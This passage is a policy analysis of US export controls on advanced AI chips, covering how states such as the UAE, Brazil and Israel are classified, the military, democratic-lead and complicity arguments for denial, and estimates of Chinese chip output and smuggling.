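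### States that do not fit

| State | V-Dem category, 2025 report | US treatment of advanced AI chips, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Licence required, except for government agencies and approved firms |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Licence required; large sales approved |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | Licence required; large sales approved |
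| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Licence required, except for American-headquartered buyers |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | Licence required, except for American-headquartered buyers |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | No licence for the destination alone |

According to Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026), the UAE was until July 2026 a security partner that looked on paper like a serious diversion risk. BIS then moved it from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The reasons given in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) include decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and an export control system that BIS considers a leader in the region. None of the reasons concerns how the country chooses its rulers or treats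 its citizens.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that when BIS moved the UAE to A:5, it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips by naming the UAE expressly. Government agencies, including the defence ministry, are exempt, but state-owned corporations are not. This distinction makes more sense if BIS's main worry is resale rather than what an autocratic government might do with AI, since a trading company is a likelier route to China than a ministry. The licence exception for A:5 members even covers certain goods under "crime control" rules, which exist partly to protect human rights.

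Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, received approval for only 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Becoming U.S. companies would give Washington more legal power to compel them, but Abu Dhabi would still have power over their staff and buildings in the UAE.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar, too, were allowed to buy American chips after relations improved. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), Washington used to ban major chip sales to Gulf states because it feared the chips would reach China. In 2025 it authorised Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 each. In November 2026 it approved 300,000 for Qatar. Up to 200,000 of these will go into American-owned data centres, and the rest will go to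 QAI, the Qatari state's AI company.

Some arguments against these sales do depend on regime type. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sets out the case for keeping advanced AI within a small group of allies. A host government with physical access to a data centre could steal model weights or, if it expected a breakthrough, seize the whole site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, although the company's servers were not in Saudi Arabia. American ownership of a data centre offers limited protection against a government that controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply.

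Brazil is a democracy and belongs to two of the older non-proliferation regimes that BIS uses to sort Group A, but Lucas (2026) notes in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* that it is the only Latin American country among the five that BIS added to its risk list in November for diversion risk.

BIS hasn't explained why it chose Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely reason is a large data centre that TikTok has planned at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't fully explain the decision, because BIS could already require a licence for chips meant for a Chinese-owned tenant in any country. Suspicion of one tenant is therefore a weak reason to cover every buyer in Brazil.

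Singapore is rich, orderly and friendly to the United States, and it is also a trading hub that handles a very large volume of electronics. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and a major buyer of Nvidia's AI processors, of diverting technology to China. A suspicion about one firm doesn't establish how much technology is diverted through the country as a whole, and this one has nothing to do with Singapore's electoral system.

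Israel's difficulty comes from old lists. It is in D:4, but also in A:6, a second tier of partners that BIS exempts from the chip licences D:4 would otherwise trigger. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030. Yet Israeli chip designers cannot become "authorised", because, as Holland & Knight point out, the only qualifying countries apart from Taiwan are those in A:1 and A:5. Israel is not in A:1 because it is not a Wassenaar participant, and BIS has never put it in A:5. The UAE is now in A:5, so on the country test alone an Emirati designer could qualify where an Israeli one could not, a result BIS probably did not intend.

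### Companies and products that cross borders

Suppose Chinese engineers found an AI company in Beijing, move it to Singapore, set up a Singaporean parent and take investment from both countries. The company passes the headquarters test. The founders' nationality doesn't count, because BIS looks at whether people are located in D:5 countries and whether companies have headquarters or parents there. Anyone selling the company chips still needs a licence, but only because it is in Singapore, and they would also need one to sell to a long-established Singaporean bank.

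Holland & Knight read the customer checks in the November rule as widening the "ultimate parent" test from ownership to control, which is closer to what matters. Beijing still has ways to press a company if the founders' families, half the engineers and the largest customers remain in China, but it has few if everyone and everything has left. The company's address is therefore very little help in deciding whether it is authoritarian-aligned.

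A product can have a supplier headquartered in Europe and still be built on a Chinese open-weight model. For example, a French firm might download the weights, adapt the model and sell a document assistant that runs on servers in France. Beijing cannot order the firm to do anything, and no customer data need go to China. The EU's AI Act applies to providers on the EU market wherever they are established.

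A Chinese company still trained the model. It may have shaped how the model answers political questions, or left a flaw that the French firm has not found, and moving the file to another server fixes neither problem. Later versions also depend on the Chinese company's willingness to publish them. Running the model in France therefore does not remove every concern, though it would be a mistake to treat the product like a chatbot that a company in China operates. The legal treatment of such models falls under inbound restrictions.

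### Whether talk of values is a cover for alignment

A critic can conclude from these cases that democratic values don't govern the controls. If they did, Washington would sometimes forgo gains such as a profitable sale to a friendly autocracy. Instead the United States supplies autocracies that buy its weapons and invest in its economy, and puts a democracy on a diversion list without explaining why. Even the restrictive club that Winter-Levy describes would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE because of their weaker alignment with American interests, closer ties to US adversaries and more transactional foreign policies. BIS now includes three of those four countries in A:5.

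This is largely right as a description of the American lists, but the form of government may still be relevant to risk. Every government on the 2021 list of foreign adversaries was an autocracy by V-Dem's classification. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, so the list included roughly one autocracy in fifteen and no democracies. The US government wrote the list and may be quicker to see hostility in an autocracy, so the comparison isn't independent evidence. Even so, it suggests that democracy is quite a good reason to presume a state isn't hostile, though autocracy is a poor reason to presume that it is.

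Regime type is most useful for judging how easily a government can force a company to obey it. Where the ruler controls the courts, a company's promise to resist a secret order offers little protection, even if its managers are sincere. This applies to Abu Dhabi as well as Beijing, and alignment doesn't remove the risk, because a ruler who changes sides keeps control of the data centres. Democracies also reverse their policies, sometimes after a single election, but their governments usually face more resistance if they try to seize a company's property.

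Regime type is of little use for predicting diversion. BIS cannot tell from Brazil's elections whether a server that arrives at Santos will stay in Brazil. To judge that, officials need customs records, inspections and a cooperative counterpart in Brasília.

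## The arguments for denying advanced AI to authoritarian states

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first chip controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, including the surveillance of its own citizens (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Another argument has since become prominent, largely through Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei: democracies should stay ahead in AI because whoever leads will shape how the world uses it.

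Politicians and companies tend to offer these reasons together, but the reasons rest on different premises, and an objection that defeats one often doesn't apply to the others. They also differ on whether, and why, it matters that the target state is authoritarian.

### Military security

American officials have relied mainly on this argument:

1. Advanced AI adds greatly to a state's military, intelligence and cyber power.
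2. A state needs a lot of computing power to develop and use advanced AI, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply.
3. Denying that computing power to a hostile state slows it down.
4. The delay is worth more than it costs.
5. Conclusion: the United States and its allies should deny advanced computing power to hostile states.

The 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) cites China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology. In January 2025 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). BIS gave a narrower purpose for the remote access rule of November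 2026, saying it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The January 2026 decision to review sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case fits this history less well. Applications linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programmes are still likely to be denied, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). That policy only makes sense if officials can tell a military customer from a commercial one. If military-civil fusion works the way BIS described it in 2022, they often can't, because a chip sold to an internet company may end up serving the army. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress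 that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" in areas from nuclear weapons design to autonomous drones (quoted in Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026).

The argument that advanced AI adds to military power is easiest to make for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. An attacker who had the model first could have exploited such flaws without needing a factory or trained soldiers.

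Claims about conventional war are more speculative. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggests that a country three years behind in powerful AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. No war has tested this analogy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also count. A model that coordinates a drone swarm is of little use without the drones, and China makes far more of them than the United States. Political will also matters. The Taliban outlasted an enemy with far better technology. So the premise is well supported for hacking and intelligence analysis, but much less certain for a war over territory.

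Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology adviser who now works for Anthropic, is probably the ablest advocate of the premise that computing power is the bottleneck for China's AI development. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that China already has talented engineers, electricity and capital, and that hardware will remain the constraint only for a limited time.

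Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, measured by total processing performance. Nvidia would go from producing 25 times as much as Huawei to producing 50 times as much. But these figures compare only the two companies' output, and Chinese developers also use American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that export controls treat AI as a matter of hardware, and that the technology has outgrown this approach. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model performed nearly as well as a leading OpenAI model although the company had only weaker chips. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, replies in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that efficient methods help a follower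 catch up cheaply but can't replace computing power at the frontier. Anthropic adds that researchers need computing power to find better methods, because they find them by running experiments.

James Sanders, an analyst quoted in the same article, reconciles much of this by arguing that pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less. If that is right, hardware is a real bottleneck, but controls on it can only delay a particular capability. A dangerous model that needs a giant cluster to train today may need only a modest one in a few years.

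Estimates of how far denial slows China differ widely, but even a real delay has drawbacks. One is lost sales. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. A serious cutoff could weaken the armed forces that chip controls are meant to protect.

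Denying China advanced chips may also push it to build its own sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its large semiconductor programmes years before the controls. It did, but Chinese customers had less reason to buy from Huawei while they could buy from Nvidia.

President Trump has defended H200 sales partly on the grounds that the United States receives 25% of their value. The money would offset some of the commercial cost, but it doesn't affect whether the chips strengthen the Chinese army. If Pottinger is right that they do, 25% is inadequate compensation.

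The value of a delay depends above all on how the United States uses it. A new model might expose security flaws in banks and power grids a year before China has a similar model. The delay is very valuable if the owners fix those flaws in that time, but otherwise it only postpones an attack.

### The democratic lead

The military argument would apply to a hostile democracy, if there were one. Amodei's argument depends on how a state is governed:

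1. Whoever leads in AI will largely shape how the world uses it.
2. Democracies would use that influence better than authoritarian states would.
3. Denying chips and chipmaking tools to authoritarian states keeps democracies ahead.
4. Pursuing the lead does not create dangers as great as the one it averts.
5. Conclusion: democracies should take the lead and deny authoritarian states what they need to catch up.

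Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out a version of this argument under the name "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critique of the idea.

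In June 2026 Amodei restated the proposal with conditions for membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the standards. Amodei writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but in the same essay he praises the MATCH Act, with its pressure on allies to copy American controls, as a good first step.

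Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the argument through two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and stops Chinese developers from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the outputs). By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the norms for AI, and the United States has leverage over Beijing in negotiations. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open. By 2028, Chinese models are only months behind, the Chinese state has adopted AI faster than Western governments have, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba serve much of the developing world.

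Anthropic calls the scenarios hypothetical, but its choice of scenarios helps its argument. They pair strict controls with a large American lead and lax controls with near parity. None has China catching up despite strict controls or staying behind despite lax ones, though either could happen. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, goes further and calls the company's position dogma. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic's paper gives a fair amount of evidence about chips, though much less about politics. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the restrictions it recommends.

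**Whether the leader shapes how others use AI.** After ChatGPT's release, some American policymakers came to believe that whoever first built AI with human-level general abilities would seize lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Bauschard asks which capabilities such a lead covers, how large it must be and how long it must last. *2028* takes a more careful view, rejecting the idea of a finish line and conceding that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead if it put them to use faster and sold them more cheaply.

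Export controls that deny China chips hold back Chinese models and leave Chinese companies with less hardware to sell abroad. But a ministry in Nairobi could still choose a cheap Chinese model over an expensive American one, so influence over how the world uses AI would also depend on price and on who is willing to sell.

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier AI company is based in the United States, so "democracies lead" means in practice that one democracy leads and the others depend on it. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it made no exception for allies.

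404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* (2025) describes the choice as all-powerful AI owned by either Americans or the Chinese. Current Affairs objects to portraying democracies as good and autocracies as bad, and points out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would strengthen the most lethal armed forces in the world, whoever commands them.

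Amodei accepts much of the worry that democracies could also abuse AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* has a section on how AI could let a democratic government, or a company, seize power. A drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers would refuse, and a surveillance system could infer the private details of every citizen's life from data the state can already legally buy. Amodei's proposals include banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and stopping agencies from buying data in bulk.

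A defender of the argument can reply that some country will lead, and that it should be the United States because its leaders are more restrained than China's. Elections and courts restrain an American president to some degree, and nothing similar restrains the leadership in Beijing. This is a good reply, but it depends on the restraints lasting, and AI might weaken them. The argument therefore needs the safeguards that Amodei proposes. Without them, the case for an American lead gets weaker as the lead grows, because a state that no rival can challenge has also lost an outside check on its conduct. That counts against Amodei's later call, reported by NDTV, for a lead "as large as possible".

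Tegmark calls the entente's pursuit of a lead in AI a "suicide race". He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. If so, both sides would lose whichever got there first, whereas a country can gain something by winning an arms race. He argues that a Western dash for AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that each side would cut corners on safety to win. He would rather develop AI tools that people can control, under national safety standards, and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe.

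*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an excerpt from the Current Affairs article, makes the point using the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. A state takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees it as preparation for attack and responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

Anthropic replies that a large lead would instead make the race safer, because companies cut corners when a competitor is close behind, and a larger lead would give the leader time to test its models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the American lead to allow more time for managing risks.

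ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not distill American models or copy methods that have already worked. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less to copy. A six-month American pause would probably use up less of the lead than simply subtracting six months suggests. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

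The reply works only if the leader does slow down. In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. This makes the promise to use the lead for safety more believable. But the decision isn't Amodei's alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

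The objection is also stronger against the entente's race to build AGI than against its denial of chips to China. These are separate policies, and Washington could keep the chip controls while slowing its own developers. Tegmark's main complaint would then no longer apply, but the security dilemma would remain, since Beijing would still see a rival trying to hold it down.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about which disaster is more likely. People who expect AI to stay under control, and fear that a dictatorship could use it to make itself permanent, will care above almost all else about who builds AGI first, while people who think nobody will be able to control it will care little about that.

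Denying China advanced AI could make cooperation on safety harder. Amodei acknowledges that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what such cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if Washington is also restricting China's computing power. Anthropic maintains that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, but offers no example of this.

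Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They would use the threat of trade restrictions to bring about a mutual slowdown. Export controls would then serve a different purpose from the one Amodei gives them. They are useful in bargaining only if the government imposing them is willing to lift them, and a policy of keeping the largest possible lead would never allow that.

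Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition, so inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not only in friendly countries. The nuclear powers built alliances, but also an inspection system that covered rivals. Ryan admits that inspection is harder in biology, where talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Brundage (2025), in *New Article with Grace Werner*, reasons that China will have powerful AI whatever Washington does, so the United States has an interest in helping to make it safe.

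The chip controls have not ended contact between the two governments. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, were expected to discuss AI governance in September 2026. But talking is much easier than agreeing to inspections, and a government that suspects foreigners of wanting to hold it back has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

### Complicity in repression

The third argument concerns what a supplier takes part in, and it can succeed even if the sale makes no difference to anyone's power:

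1. Some governments use AI for mass surveillance and persecution.
2. Companies that knowingly supply the technology for this contribute to it.
3. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to serious persecution, even if it would have happened anyway.
4. Conclusion: companies should not supply technology for such uses, and their governments may forbid them to.

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), analysed a phone app that the region's police used. The app fed personal details into a central system and directed officers to investigate people for ordinary conduct such as using too much electricity. Anthropic argues that AI will make this kind of repression cheaper and more pervasive, because it can do the watching for which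 rulers have so far needed people.

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Chinese authorities used a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, for surveillance, and that the centre ran on processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse.

American law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) act on human rights grounds. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression in Xinjiang, including the region's public security bureau and the camera maker Hikvision. In the 2022 announcement of chip export controls, Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, said that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation".

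EU law ties the restriction more closely to how the goods will be used. Under Article 5 of the 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted surveillance technology once the authorities tell it that the goods may be intended for such abuses. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The article covers only goods specially designed for covert surveillance, so it does not apply to general-purpose AI chips. Article 9, which the Netherlands used for its chipmaking controls, is broader. It lets a member state restrict other unlisted goods to protect human rights or public security.

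A chip can run a hospital's scanner or a police database, and the seller may never learn which. The claim that sellers contribute to repression is therefore strong for a company that installs face recognition for a police force, but weak for one that sells processors to a Chinese online shop. The argument supports much less than a ban on all sales to a country, unless the state can take over whatever its companies buy.

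The technical thresholds in the chip controls also fit the argument badly. Police can match faces on much weaker hardware than a frontier developer needs, so a control that starts at a TPP of 4,800 lets through a lot of equipment that is adequate for persecution.

**Does it matter that someone else would sell?** Suppose a police force orders 500 servers to pick out members of a minority in street-camera footage. If company A refuses the order, company B will deliver the same servers in the same week at the same price.

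A's effect is the difference between what happens if it sells and what happens if it refuses. Here the sale has no effect on the minority, since the police pick out the same people either way. A's contribution is its part in what actually happens. If A sells, the police use its servers to pick those people out, and A can't truthfully deny having helped. A supplier who says that somebody else would have sold the servers is right that its sale made no difference, but it still contributed.

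Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that someone contributes to a wrong if the contribution doesn't change the outcome. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973, about a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and must decide whether to take a job developing them, knowing that a keener candidate will take it otherwise. A strict consequentialist would say the chemist should accept, because only outcomes count. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each person has for what they themselves do. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally join in a wrong are accountable for it whatever difference they make. His principle applies to a company that designs a system for the police. But a chip seller who merely knows how the chips are used doesn't intend the persecution, so the third premise needs a stricter rule that also covers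 knowing help.

A critic will say that refusing to sell only spares the seller from complicity. The minority gains nothing, the seller's employees lose work, and B may be less scrupulous about what else it supplies. This objection is serious when a company acts alone. If there are five possible suppliers and each expects the other four to sell, no single refusal has any effect, but all five refusing together would leave the police without servers. A law that binds every supplier in a country, or an agreement between the countries where they are based, makes refusal effective. Even before such a law exists, the complicity argument gives each company a reason to refuse, but the military argument doesn't, because withholding a chip achieves nothing if the rival can easily buy it elsewhere.

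The argument also applies to friendly autocracies and abusive democracies. If an Emirati or Saudi security agency wants AI to track dissidents, the supplier should refuse, just as it should refuse the police in Xinjiang. The United States doesn't follow this principle in practice, since it has a chip licence exemption for the UAE's government agencies.

The objection to aiding surveillance also applies to democracies. A company that refuses to help Beijing watch a minority can't consistently help an elected government do the same, although a victim in a democracy has a better chance of stopping it in court. Export law is poorly suited to preventing much of this surveillance because it doesn't cover domestic sales. The EU regulation, for example, doesn't apply when a French company sells to the French police, and only domestic law can restrict that sale.

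### The answers from Beijing and from free traders

Chinese officials respond mainly by disputing the motive behind these arguments. Asked about Amodei's September 2026 essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

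These statements come from an interested government, and a selfish motive wouldn't make the American premises false. A statement by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, is more awkward for the American case. He wrote that "certain nations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, which put China's infrastructure at serious risk. This is the first premise of the military argument, applied to the United States. If it justifies withholding chips from China, it also gives China a reason to withhold rare earths from the United States. To explain why only its own restrictions are legitimate, a state needs an argument besides military danger, usually that democracies use power better. Beijing also disputes the facts behind the complicity argument, denying the persecution and describing its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, but the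 evidence is heavily against it.

Supporters of free trade answer that selling abroad makes America stronger. When Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, it said that America wins through innovation, competition and sharing its technologies with the world. Sales pay for research, and customers who build on American chips come to depend on them. The Cipher Brief interprets the conditional sales that Trump allowed as a bet of this kind, which keeps some leverage by controlling access. Customers who are refused may turn to Huawei, which has offered to build data centres for Egypt.

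Nvidia profits from the sales it defends, but that is no reason to dismiss its argument. The argument is strongest for customers such as Egypt, which have a real choice of supplier. It is weaker for China, because sales create dependence only if the buyer is willing to become dependent. After Washington moved to allow H200 sales to China, Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, according to Esposito and Sergi. The free-trade argument also does little to answer the complicity argument. Trade benefits the buyer as well as the seller, and that is the problem when the buyer is a police force persecuting a minority.

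### Why the arguments lead to different restrictions

Each argument, taken alone, would lead a government to restrict different goods, target different buyers, and lift the restrictions at a different time.

| | Military security | Democratic lead | Complicity in repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chips, tools and models that add to military or cyber power and are hard to get elsewhere | Whatever determines who leads: the best chips, chipmaking tools, access to frontier models | Whatever serves persecution, including cheap and old equipment |
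| Targets | Hostile states, and anyone likely to pass goods to them | Authoritarian states that could reach the frontier, hostile or not | Abusive agencies and their suppliers in any country |
| End date | When the state stops being hostile, or has the capability anyway | When the state meets the coalition's standards, or the lead no longer matters | When the abuse stops |

If a Chinese drug company wants to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, the complicity argument gives no reason to refuse. The military argument gives one if the army could get access to the chips, and the democratic-lead argument gives one even if it couldn't, because the order adds to China's computing power. If an Emirati police force wants a few dozen older processors to identify protesters, only the complicity argument gives a reason to refuse, because the order is too small to affect the balance of power or the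 race for the frontier.

The two arguments also stop applying at different times. Once Huawei can mass-produce a chip as good as the H200, withholding the H200 no longer protects anyone from the Chinese army, but a company that sells it to the police in Xinjiang still contributes to what the police do with it.

Allies can therefore agree to deny China one machine and still disagree about another. A Dutch government that accepts the military argument has a reason to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, but that argument alone doesn't justify giving up sales of older equipment that adds little to Chinese military power, even if stopping those sales would help American developers stay ahead.

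## Whether export controls slow the states they target

The military argument and the argument for a democratic lead both assume that denying chips to a state holds back its AI. Nearly all the evidence concerns China. If the assumption is correct there, China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls, and therefore has weaker models or uses them less.

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. A Chinese model that matches an American one might have been ahead without them, and one that trails might have trailed anyway. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports an industry forecast of very fast growth, but growth could have been faster without controls.

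Researchers can't observe how China would have developed without export controls. Most compare China with the United States, which differs in much besides its access to chips, or compare China before and after the October 2022 controls, a period when the whole industry was changing. A few try to model what would have happened without the controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions.

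China's share of the market is another rough guide to the controls' effect. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had been generating 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. But only about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If China had kept its old share, it might have twice as much AI computing power. The real loss is probably smaller, because American companies' spending has grown so fast that China's share would have fallen anyway, and because the 10% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

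### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and models, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would have the same rated computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch's range and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

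The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates Huawei's output to be lower than Epoch does. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At the chips' rated performance, IFP's American total is close to Epoch's figure for Nvidia, so the two groups disagree mainly about Huawei.

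These figures are modelled estimates, not factory counts, though Epoch's total matches a press report of Huawei's own shipping plans. They also measure theoretical performance. Epoch expects the gap to be wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

The shortfall has two main causes, and the controls contribute directly to both. The first is less advanced manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can with the process behind Nvidia's newest chips. The second is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch's estimate, about 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000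 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The evidence that export controls slow China is strongest for chipmaking, because the main things China lacks are known to be extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and both are on control lists. China might have trailed in chipmaking without the controls, but it could have bought the equipment.

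The US government also limits how powerful a chip China can buy from abroad, and has recently changed that limit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips was 23.6-fold, and that the changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative journalists describe as diverted or missing by the end of 2025. To account for undetected cases, Epoch models the total in two ways. One starts from the known cases and assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. The other multiplies the number of illicit sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of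 China's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is too wide to support confident claims about enforcement. If the low end is right, most smuggling has already led to an investigation, but if the high end is right, China smuggled more AI computing power than it got legally. Earlier estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk are similar to Epoch's, but all three rely on much of the same press reporting, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

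The court cases are good evidence of how smugglers work but much weaker evidence of how much they move. The largest concerns employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the front company could not store or use what it was buying, and that most of the servers went on to China through brokers. These are accusations, and most of the allegations in Epoch's count were still unproven in court as of April 2026. In another case, involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that chips reached China, but it covers only 1,776 H100s, a little over 1% of the computing power that Epoch attributes to the Supermicro scheme.

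Customs records can point to chip smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit.

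### Rented chips

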